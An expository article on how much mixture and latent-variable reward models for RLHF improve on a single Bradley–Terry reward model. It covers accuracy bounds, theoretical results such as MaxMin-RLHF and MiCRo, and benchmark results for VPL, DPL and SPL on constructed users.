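# How much mixture and latent-variable reward models improve on a single reward model

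## What is being compared, and what counts as a gain

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two responses a person prefers, then use its scores to train a language model or a robot controller, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training data come from annotators, either people or simulations of people, who compare or rate responses. Developers usually fit one reward function to all the annotators' choices, which assumes that everyone has the same tastes apart from noise. Two kinds of model drop that assumption. A mixture reward model has several weighted reward functions, each meant to describe one type of annotator. A latent-variable reward model has one reward function with an extra input, an unobserved description of the user that the model infers from that user's choices.

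Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the motive for these models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. If 51% of an audience prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that cannot tell people apart either disappoints the same 49% every time or, by alternating, disappoints everyone about half the time. The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Reported gains over a single reward model range from a point or two of accuracy to more than twenty-five, but the studies differ in their users, baselines and measures of success. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that researchers have typically evaluated such methods on different datasets, which rules out a fair comparison.

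### From choices to a policy

RLHF has two stages, which Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, set out plainly. Developers first fit a reward function to the annotators' choices. They then tune the policy, meaning the language model or robot controller itself, so that its outputs earn high reward. The first stage nearly always rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

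P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two responses, r is the reward function and "≻" means "preferred to". The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability the formula gives to the annotators' choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise choices determine only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

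In the second stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling, an alternative that takes less compute, draws n responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score.

When annotators disagree, the fitted r still puts all responses on one scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the choice but isn't given to the model. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking ignores how much the outcome matters to anyone. In their hypothetical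 case, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed to know about it.

### Several rewards in place of one

A mixture reward model replaces the single logistic term with a weighted average of K of them:

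P(a ≻ b | x) = Σₖ wₖ σ(rₖ(x, a) − rₖ(x, b))

Each rₖ is the reward function of one assumed group, and the weights wₖ are positive and sum to one. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the weights depend on the prompt, whereas an earlier version of the idea kept them fixed. Training maximises the likelihood of the whole sum, with a term that discourages any one reward function from taking all the weight. It doesn't need annotator identifiers, which link each choice to the annotator who made it.

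The latent-variable version keeps one function and gives it a second argument. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, write the reward as r(s, z), where s is the thing to be scored (for a language model, a prompt together with a response) and z is a vector describing the user:

P(a ≻ b | z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

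An encoder network estimates the unobserved z from comparisons that the same user has already made, and it trains together with the reward function by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood. The training data must therefore contain several choices from each annotator and identify which choices came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues envisage a new user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey at test time, before the model adapts.

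Per-user embeddings (a learned vector for each annotator identifier) and weighted sums of shared rewards belong to the same family, because in both a short description of the user changes the score. Barreto and colleagues use a weighted sum in which all users share a set of learned reward features and only the weights are personal, so adapting to a new user requires only a small logistic regression. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also build on factorised rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and uses one model to infer a new user's reward from a few choices.

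The flexibility of all these designs has a drawback, which Park, Liu and Kong (2024) describe in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* as a trade-off between bias and variance. Separate rewards avoid the error of treating different people as if they had the same preferences, but each reward has fewer choices to learn from. Where people mostly agree, the single model may be better.

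### Four measures of improvement

Authors use "improvement" to mean a gain in at least four quantities. Likelihood is the probability the model gives to the choices people made, usually reported as a cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Pair accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model picks the response the annotator chose. For personalised models, it assumes a known user, meaning one the model has some information about. Accuracy for the worst-served group is pair accuracy counted only over the people whose choices the model predicts worst. Policy quality is the quality of the responses a policy produces, often reported as a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one policy's output to another's.

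An example with two hypothetical people shows the differences. Ada likes detail and Ben likes brevity, the same pair of tastes Poddar and colleagues use in their illustration. Every comparison is between a long response and a short one. Each person picks the kind they prefer nine times in ten, and Ada made four fifths of the comparisons in the data. The Bradley–Terry and mixture formulas then give the following results.

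| Model | Loss | Pair accuracy, overall | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0.57 | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| Mixture, nothing known about the user | 0.57 | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| Mixture, one earlier choice by the same user | 0.44 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Reward model told who is choosing | 0.33 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mixture has learned both tastes correctly, but without user context (past comparisons, a profile or a stated criterion) it always predicts the long response, just as the single model does. Without that context, a mixture can beat a flexible single reward model only where no single reward scale fits the pooled odds, which may happen when people compare three or more responses with one another. With one earlier choice from each user, the mixture's accuracy rises from 10% to 82% for Ben and falls from 90% to 82% for Ada, because when her earlier choice is unusual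 for her, the model predicts Ben's taste instead. Average accuracy rises by eight points. A paper that reported only this average would not show the size of Ben's gain or that accuracy fell for Ada.

Likelihood can also improve without any change in accuracy. Suppose that Ada and Ben both prefer the long response, she 95% of the time and he 60%, and that they contribute equal numbers of comparisons. Giving the model the annotator's identity lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.53 to 0.44, but the model still picks the long response for both and is still right 77.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues review models that represent such differences by multiplying the reward difference by an annotator's reliability β. Two people with the same reward and different positive values of β prefer the same response and differ only in how consistently they choose it. The main theorem of Shen and colleagues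 gives a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss of any single Bradley–Terry model, so it does not translate directly into accuracy.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results for the people for whom personalisation matters most. Dong and colleagues therefore classify as a minority user anyone whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time. In one of their datasets, built from eight simulated users, one user matched the majority on only 33% of pairs. Barreto and colleagues also distinguish "intra-user" generalisation, measured on annotators already in the training data, from "inter-user" generalisation, measured on annotators whose choices were not used in training. A model can do well on the first by memorising its annotators' tastes and still be of no use for new people.

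A better reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, which may be unlike anything in the comparisons, and the reward model's errors can be large there. Suppose Ben's personal reward model has learned "shorter is better" from pairs in which every response had at least forty words. It may predict all his held-out choices correctly and still train a policy that answers him in one word. Poddar and colleagues also found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales. Stretching one user's scale doesn't change the order of that user's responses, so it doesn't affect pair accuracy, but it makes it harder to train one policy for many users. They rescaled the rewards to compensate. Finally, a policy that receives no information about Ben will answer him as it answers Ada, however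 accurately the reward model predicts his preferences.

Similar gains in predicting choices can come with different gains in the win rate of the resulting responses. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, the personalised reward beat the pooled one at predicting choices by a similar margin on two datasets, but the win rate rose by around 10% on one and by over 25% on the other.

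### Three controls

A mixture or latent-variable model usually differs from its baseline in more than the number of reward functions. Readers can credit a gain to the extra reward functions only if they know that the single model was strong and that both models had the same information about annotators and the same tuning.

A strong single-model baseline starts from the same pretrained network as the mixture or latent-variable model it is compared with, and has enough suitable data to perform as well as one reward function can. Shen and colleagues meet the first condition, since their single-reward and static-mixture baselines use the same 3-billion-parameter model as their method. But they removed every training pair on which all the rating dimensions agreed. This filter makes sense for finding differences between groups, though it also removes the comparisons best suited to a single reward.

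Equal annotator information matters because a personalised model typically receives something at test time that the baseline does not. Shen and colleagues give their router, the small network that sets the mixture weights, a stated criterion for each comparison and fifty labelled examples per criterion. They list the single reward model as having only binary labels. Barreto and colleagues controlled for this difference. Besides an unadapted baseline, they tested a trained single model after retraining its last layer on the same ten choices from each new user that their own model received. Any advantage over this retrained baseline cannot come merely from having seen the user's choices. Giving a single reward model the user's criterion in its prompt would be another such check.

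Tuning is the hardest of the three for outsiders to verify. These models have many settings, including the number of reward functions, the strength of the regularisation and the number of past choices in the context. Poddar and colleagues report that on larger datasets they had to duplicate each training example with several different contexts before the encoder learned well. Such effort is legitimate, but a baseline left at its default settings will perform somewhat worse for reasons unrelated to having one reward. The same can happen to rival personalised methods. Barreto and colleagues implemented a non-linear competitor that did poorly, and they suggested that it probably had too many parameters for ten examples, so it is unclear how a smaller version would have done.

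### Constructed users and real annotators

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, which researchers create by splitting a dataset according to attribute scores or by writing preference rules. Poddar and colleagues took a dataset that scores each response on several attributes and defined one user who always prefers the more helpful response and another who always prefers the more honest one. They then removed the pairs on which the two users agreed or had no preference, so that a single reward model could do no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues defined each user as a list of thirteen likes and dislikes over features that a program can compute, such as a response's length or number of adverbs, and had the user choose the response that scored higher. These experiments show whether a method can recover differences in taste when they exist, but not how large those differences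 are among real people.

Real annotators disagree less systematically and choose less consistently than constructed users. Dong and colleagues found at least some disagreement on every pair in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built around opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. In a set of Reddit summaries, they found disagreement among the five most active annotators on 49% of pairs. Their constructed users were perfectly consistent, but they doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. By their account, personalisation can at most raise accuracy from what a single reward model already reaches to the consistency of the people it predicts.

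Raw agreement rates do not show where a dataset lies between those bounds. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data. People disagree partly because their tastes differ, which a personalised model could learn, and partly because of haste or near-ties, which no model can learn. Separating these causes requires asking the same person the same question twice, and preference datasets seldom include such repeats.

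In a middle case, researchers use existing reward models as the annotators. Barreto and colleagues used eight and then ten models that other developers had trained on human choices, and discarded the examples on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. Such annotators partly reflect real opinion, but each gives the same answer every time and represents an average of many people, so they belong with the constructed users. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their method's advantage would grow if the individuals behind those averages replaced the models. It might also shrink, since individuals would bring back the inconsistency that the averaging removed.

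## How large the gain can be in theory

A short calculation gives an upper limit on how much a personalised reward model can improve pair accuracy. Suppose there are two types of annotator, and everyone of the same type has the same preferences. Let p be the majority type's share of the comparisons, and d the share of pairs on which the types prefer different responses. Let e be the chance that a label is flipped, meaning that it records the opposite of what the annotator's type prefers. Let q be the chance that the model correctly identifies the type of the user whose choice it is predicting.

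On pairs where the types agree, a single reward model and a personalised one both pick the shared favourite, and both are right with probability 1 − e. Any difference comes from the other pairs. There the best single model picks the majority's favourite, which matches the label if a majority annotator labelled correctly or a minority annotator's label flipped. Its accuracy on these pairs is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The personalised model picks the favourite of whichever type it has identified, so its accuracy has the same form with q in place of p. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by d gives

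gain = d(q − p)(1 − 2e)

Only the excess of q over p adds to the gain, because a model that always guesses "majority" already identifies the type with probability p. The formula reproduces the earlier table for Ada and Ben, who disagree on every pair (d = 1, p = 0.8, e = 0.1). One earlier choice identifies the user with probability q = 0.9, so the gain is 1 × (0.9 − 0.8) × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

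Real pairs are less divisive. Take d = 0.3, p = 0.6 and e = 0.1:

| Test pairs | Chance of identifying the type (q) | Best single reward model | Personalised model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 80.4% | 90.0% | 9.6 |
| All pairs | 0.8 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 4.8 |
| All pairs | 0.6 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Only pairs on which the types disagree | 1 | 58.0% | 90.0% | 32 |

The last row covers the same people and models as the first, but its test leaves out the agreed pairs. This sets d to 1 and more than triples the gain. Some studies with constructed users build their test sets this way, so their figures are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

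The formula also gives a quick check on large reported gains. The minority's share is at most one half, so the gain is at most d(1 − 2e)/2. With 10% of labels flipped, a gain of 25 points over the best single model requires people to disagree on at least 62.5% of the test pairs, even with equal groups and perfect identification. The same limit holds for more than two types if d counts every pair on which they are not unanimous. The limit depends a good deal on e, which repeated questions would reveal. An annotator with e = 0.1 would give the same answer twice 82% of the time.

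Even a model that has learned both types perfectly is limited by how well it can identify a new user's type, and choices on pairs where the types agree don't help. In the example, two earlier choices on randomly drawn pairs let the model guess the type correctly about 75% of the time, for a gain of 3.7 points. Eight such choices raise the accuracy to about 92% and the gain to 7.7 points. Two choices on pairs known to divide the types give a gain of 7.6 points, so which questions a short survey asks may matter more than how many.

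### When majority choices form no consistent order

The calculation assumes that one reward function can reproduce the majority choice on every pair. Rewards are numbers, so if a scores above b and b above c, then a must score above c. But majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a reward function can match all the majority choices if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle.

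In a textbook example, three equal groups of people rank three responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. If labels are noiseless, predicting the majority's preference is right 67% of the time on each pair. Any single reward function must get at least one pair backwards, so it averages at most 56%. A model that doesn't have to score all responses on a single scale could gain 11 percentage points without knowing anything about the user, and knowing the user's group would add another 33.

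With two types and one flip rate this can't happen, since the majority choices are the majority type's own ranking, but it can when the types differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose that 60% of annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, while the other 40% have rewards of 0, 2.5 and 5. Pooled choices then favour b over a, c over b, and a over c, each by about 53 to 47. The best single reward function correctly predicts an average of 51% of choices on these three pairs, against 53% for the majority choice. When strength varies, the pooled favourite can also differ from the larger type's favourite. If 60% of people prefer a but choose it only 55% of the time, and 40% prefer b and choose it 95% of the time, then b wins 65% of the comparisons.

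It is less clear how often cycles reduce accuracy. Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. They also proved that when three or more annotators rank responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This still holds, within limits, if the annotators tend to favour some responses over others. But even with a cycle somewhere among many responses, a reward function might still order nearly all the pairs correctly. Where a dataset has only two responses for each prompt, no cycle can arise within a prompt.

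A trained single model can also fall short of the best single model when the majority choices are consistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, not by majority choice. If 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, the majority's order is a, b, c. But b beats the alternatives 70% of the time on average and a only 60%, so the trained model puts b first. Across the three pairs, it agrees with people's choices 67% of the time on average, while a reward function that followed the majority would agree 73% of the time. Part of a gain over a trained single model may therefore come from how Bradley–Terry training aggregates opinions, and a different training objective for the single model might recover that part.

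### A mixture without user context

Without user context, a mixture reward model produces one probability for each pair of responses. Whichever response it picks, its accuracy equals how often the pooled population chooses that response. The best pick is therefore the population's more frequent choice, and adding reward functions can't improve on it. Weights that depend on the prompt, as in MiCRo, don't change this, because a single reward function also takes the prompt as input. In the formula, q equals p and the gain is zero.

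Such a mixture can still improve the predicted probabilities when no single reward scale fits the pooled odds. For example, it may predict 53% where the single model predicts 48%. The improvement changes which response is picked only if the single model was on the wrong side of 50%. This must happen for at least one pair in a preference cycle, and it can happen when the single model ranks responses by Borda count.

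Pooled choices may also not contain enough information to recover the types. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Zhao and Xia that Bradley–Terry mixtures are not identifiable in general, meaning that different sets of types can produce identical pooled odds. Many statisticians accept a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions if they make up a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter values.

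Pairwise comparisons of a few responses per prompt are not enough to identify even a two-type mixture. In the set-up of *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), a two-type mixture over n responses has 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 free scores for each type, and the share of one type. Pairwise comparisons supply only n(n − 1)/2 pooled odds. Two responses give one pooled odds for three unknowns, and four give six for seven. It takes at least five responses to have as many odds as unknowns. Reward models share parameters across prompts, which adds constraints, but then the types a mixture finds depend partly on the network's assumptions. Collecting several choices from each person is a more direct remedy, because it shows which preferences go together. If the components don't correspond to real types, user context at test time will do little to raise q.

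### The impossibility result in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on policies in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They assume a population of groups, each with its own choice probabilities, and define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between those probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' chances of choosing response a. In the worked example, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the pairs where the groups disagree.

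Each group also has its own objective for the policy, which is the expected reward under that group's reward function minus a penalty of β times the policy's divergence from the starting model. A group's "alignment gap" is how much lower a policy trained on the pooled reward scores on that objective than a policy trained for the group alone. The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap that is above zero for a sufficiently distinctive minority group. The bound rises with the group's distance from the others and falls as its share of the population grows.

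The proof goes from probabilities to rewards to policies. With unlimited data, the pooled fit converges to the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares η. With two groups, the distance between the pooled probabilities and those of a group with share η is (1 − η) times the diversity. In the worked example, the pooled chance of choosing the majority's favourite on a disagreed pair is 0.58, which is 0.32 from the majority's 0.9 and 0.48 from the minority's 0.1. Bradley–Terry probabilities change at a bounded rate as the reward parameters change, so a distance between probabilities implies a distance between rewards. Different rewards lead to different optimal policies. Since the penalised objective is curved and has one maximum, any policy other than the optimal one scores strictly lower.

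This requires the strong assumptions that the reward is linear in fixed features of bounded size, that every response has at least some minimum probability under the policy, and that one reward function reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly. The last assumption fails in general once people compare three or more responses.

In the main text, Chakraborty and colleagues state the bound in terms of a group's average diversity from all the others, which can't be right in general. For example, if three equal groups choose a over b 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, the middle group differs from both of the others, but the pooled probability is also 50%, so a single reward serves it perfectly. The proof in their appendix covers a narrower case, a unique minority group that lies further from some opposing group than any other group does. The proof's last line also uses the reward distance where,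 given the previous line, it should use the square, and the step from policies to rewards leaves out a normalising term. The size of the floor is therefore doubtful, but the floor does exist whenever a group's optimal policy differs from the pooled one, because the penalised objective has a single maximum.

The theorem compares one shared policy with a separate policy for each group, not a single reward model with a mixture. Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a reward function for each group and training one policy to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. That policy is also shared, so it must have an alignment gap for at least one group whenever the groups' optimal policies differ. Learning several rewards lets developers choose a fairer compromise, but whether that compromise is better depends on how they weigh the majority's loss against the minority's gain. To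 close the gap for everyone, a system would have to answer different users differently, which again requires knowing something about them. The theorem also does not directly concern pair accuracy, because a policy can differ from a group's optimum even when the pooled and group rewards rank every pair alike.

### MiCRo's lower bound on the loss

Shen and colleagues proved a limit on the reward model itself, stated as Theorem 3.2 of *MiCRo*. They assume K groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and a diversity condition: for every prompt, each group accounts for at least a share ρ of the choices. Write pₖ for the chance that group k prefers the first response of a pair to the second. For any reward function r, however flexible, the expected cross-entropy loss of a single Bradley–Terry model satisfies

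loss(r) ≥ H + 2ρK · E[Var(p̄₁, …, p̄_K)]

Here p̄ₖ is group k's probability averaged over the response pairs that the language model produces for a prompt, Var is the variance across equally weighted groups, and E averages over prompts. H is the loss of a model that always predicts the true probability for the group that is choosing, so it measures the noise within groups.

The argument starts from the fact that the loss of any prediction equals H plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each group's true probability and the prediction. KL divergence measures the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. Because it is convex, averaging the probabilities over response pairs before comparing them cannot increase it. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the squared difference in probability. Finally, every group has weight at least ρ, and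 the squared differences from a single number are smallest when that number is the groups' mean, which gives a bound in terms of their variance.

Nothing in these steps uses the Bradley–Terry form of the prediction. They need only a prediction that is the same for every group, and a mixture without user context also makes such a prediction. The lower bound therefore applies to that mixture just as it applies to the single model. An exact decomposition shows where the two can differ. For one pair, let γₖ be the groups' shares, m = Σₖ γₖpₖ the pooled probability and s the model's prediction. Then

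loss = (noise within groups) + Σₖ γₖ KL(pₖ ‖ m) + KL(m ‖ s)

The middle term is the loss from not knowing which group is choosing, and only user context can reduce it. The last term is the loss from failing to match the pooled odds, and it is the only term a mixture without user context can lower. A flexible single model can also bring it to zero, unless no single reward scale fits the pooled odds. The theorem's variance term is a lower bound on the middle term, so it can't be evidence that a mixture without user context fits better.

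In the worked example, noise contributes 0.325 to the loss, averaged over all pairs. Not knowing the user's type adds 0.107, so the best single model and the best mixture without user context both have a total loss of 0.432. Giving the model the user's type reduces the loss to 0.325.

Averaging over response pairs makes the published bound weaker than it appears. Shen and colleagues describe the two responses as independent draws from the same language model. If their order carries no information, every group prefers the first response half the time, regardless of its preferences. All the averages p̄ₖ are then 0.5, the variance is zero, and the theorem reduces to a loss of at least H, which is true of any model. Without the convexity step, the same argument gives a bound that uses the variance for each pair, averaged over pairs. This average is positive whenever groups differ on some pairs.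 In the worked example, the corrected bound implies that not knowing the type adds at least 0.077 to the loss, compared with the true figure of 0.107.

The bound implies rather little about pair accuracy. Groups add to the variance whenever their probabilities differ, but knowing the group changes the model's pick only if the probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. In the earlier case, where Ada chose the long response 95% of the time and Ben 60%, not knowing who was choosing raised the loss by 0.097, almost as much as in the worked example. Knowing would improve accuracy by 9.6 points in the worked example but not at all in Ada and Ben's case. An accuracy gain does imply a loss gap, since groups that prefer different responses must have different probabilities. But the loss gap alone doesn't determine the size of the accuracy gain, which has to be calculated from d, p, e and q.

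## Reward accuracy on constructed users

All four quantities in the gain formula, d(q − p)(1 − 2e), are uncertain among real annotators. Researchers who construct their users choose in advance how often the types disagree (d), how common the larger type is (p) and how often a label is flipped (e). The experiment then measures q, the chance that the model identifies the user's type, together with how well its network learns what each type likes.

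Some researchers build users from scores already in a dataset. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 response pairs, GPT-4 scored the responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Poddar and colleagues built one user who follows the helpfulness score and another who follows the honesty score. Other researchers write a rule for the user to follow, such as a ranking of pets or the lists of likes and dislikes that Barreto and colleagues used. Either way, the user makes no mistakes, and e is zero, unless the researchers add noise.

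### What the VPL encoder receives

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the latent-variable reward model of Poddar and colleagues, is often a baseline for newer methods. It receives only the prompt, the two new responses and a handful of the same user's earlier comparisons, with no name, profile or type label.

A pretrained language model turns each earlier prompt and response into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text. For each comparison, a small network merges the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses into one. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each comparison, combines these merged vectors into the mean and spread of a normal distribution over z, the description of the user. The model draws a z from this distribution, attaches it to the vector of each new response, and passes the result through another small network that outputs the reward.

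The encoder receives neither labels for the user types nor the number of types. It improves only because a more informative z makes the user's next choice easier to predict. When Poddar and colleagues plotted the encoder's outputs for the two users in one of their datasets, the outputs formed separate clusters.

### Pets and UltraFeedback-P

For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. The prompt is always the same request to talk about one kind of pet, and each comparison is between sentences about two different animals. Both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairings. Pets (Full) contains all six pairings, and Pets (Divergent) contains only the dog–cat pairing. The context is one to four of the user's choices between dogs and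 cats, any one of which is enough to identify the user's type.

UltraFeedback-P (UF-P) has two versions. UF-P-2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two agreed or were indecisive, which left about 4,000 pairs that both users labelled. The context is eight choices from a fixed pool, to simulate a short survey. UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four scores. For this version, they removed only the pairs on which all four users agreed, and then each user's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per user. The context has two to eight choices, some of which don't distinguish between certain users.

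Most of the runs used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with three random seeds. The run on the larger Llama-2-7B used one seed. The table gives pair accuracy in per cent and includes Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), which models disagreement without identifying the user.

| Test | Single reward model | DPL | VPL | Gain of VPL over single model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (Divergent), GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 | 36.7 |
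| Pets (Full), GPT-2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 | 5.1 |
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 | 24.9 |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 | 8.0 |
| UF-P-2, Llama-2-7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 | 29.2 |

On UF-P-2, the filter limits any single model to about 50% accuracy, because whichever response the model picks is right for one user and wrong for the other. The 47.2% on Llama-2-7B comes from one run, so part of its gap from 50%, and part of the 29-point gain, may be noise. On UF-P-4, some users share a preference on some pairs, so the single model can do slightly better than chance.

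VPL predicted every choice correctly on both versions of Pets, but its gain over the single model was about seven times as large on the divergent pairs alone as on the full dataset. On the divergent pairs d = 1, q = 1 and e = 0, so the formula reduces to 1 − p. If the single model's 63.3% accuracy there is the majority's share p, the gain is 36.7 points. Divergent pairs make up about one sixth of the full dataset, so the same p gives a gain of 6.1 points, close to the 5.1 that Poddar and colleagues measured. The single model reaches 95% on the full dataset because most pairs are undisputed, so that figure doesn't show how poorly it predicts choices between dogs and cats.

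### Uninformative context and users of one type

VPL's advantage depends on how reliable the user's earlier answers are. Poddar and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the answers in the context at test time. VPL still beat the single model when a quarter of the answers were flipped, and longer contexts helped. An ideal observer would show the same pattern. If every question divides two equally common types of user and each answer is wrong a quarter of the time, the observer would identify the user's type 75% of the time from two answers and about 93% of the time from eight. With half the answers flipped, the context carries no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the single model.

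VPL also gains almost nothing when there is only one kind of user. When Poddar and colleagues trained both models on the honesty user alone, the single model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. VPL's added complexity didn't reduce accuracy on this dataset, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who doesn't know in advance whether their annotators differ.

The one-user result also gives a rough estimate of q on UF-P-2. If a network that knows the type predicts its choices 77% of the time, it will be right only 23% of the time when it assumes the wrong type, because the two types always disagree. An accuracy of 74.8% then requires the encoder to find the right type in roughly 95% of cases. The 77% comes from a differently filtered dataset, but the estimate suggests that VPL's remaining errors on UF-P-2 came mostly from errors in learning GPT-4's scores, not from confusing the two users.

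Results on UF-P-4 are harder to interpret. Barreto and colleagues followed VPL's protocol as closely as they could with their own model, which learns a set of weights for each training user and so doesn't have to infer the user's type. It scored 61.6%, against VPL's reported 61.5%. The two models started from different pretrained networks, but the similar scores suggest that identifying the user was not the main obstacle here either. But 61.6% is far below the 77% for honesty alone, perhaps because honesty is easier to predict than the other three scores, or because one network learns four conflicting sets of preferences less well than it learns one.

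### Distributional Preference Learning

DPL, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, lies between a single reward model and a personalised one. It gives each response a distribution of possible rewards in place of a single number. In the simpler of its two versions, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted choice probability is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

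where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate gets a large s, which moves the prediction toward 50%. But s only changes how confident the prediction is. The model still picks the response with the higher mean, for every user. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowd workers compared responses for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in the other. The comparisons came from real people, but their instructions created the two user types. The researchers detected the mixture with r², the share of the variation in reward that the response itself explains, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the version of DPL that models reward as a normal distribution, r² was 0.89 for a model trained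 on the helpfulness part, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data indicated that it mixed two standards, although nothing in the training data identified them.

DPL did not recover the accuracy lost by combining helpfulness and harmlessness data. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, a single model scored 72.6% when trained only on helpfulness data and 68.2% when trained on the combined data. The two versions of DPL, also trained on the combined data, scored 68.4% and 66.2%. Separating the two standards therefore improved accuracy on these human choices by about four points, and DPL, which can show that the standards conflict but does not separate them, gained little or none of that. DPL was more useful for avoiding harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written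 to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The single model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs. The categorical version of DPL did so in 13% when it ranked responses by the first percentile of their reward distribution, a pessimistic estimate.

In VPL's experiments, DPL matched the single model almost everywhere except on Pets (Divergent), where it scored 70.6% against 63.3%. DPL uses no information about the user, so this seven-point gain can't come from personalisation. A better-trained single model could probably also have reached 70.6%, which would reduce VPL's gain over it from 37 points to 29. The result on the full dataset supports this. With p = 0.706, the formula predicts a gain of 4.9 points there, closer to the measured 5.1 than the estimate based on the single model's own score.

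### Reruns on newer networks

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (March 2026), Kim and Kim reran all three methods on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and added their own, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). Each figure is the mean percentage pair accuracy over three seeds.

| Test | Single reward model | DPL | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
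| Pets, 3B | 57.5 | 62.0 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 100 |
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

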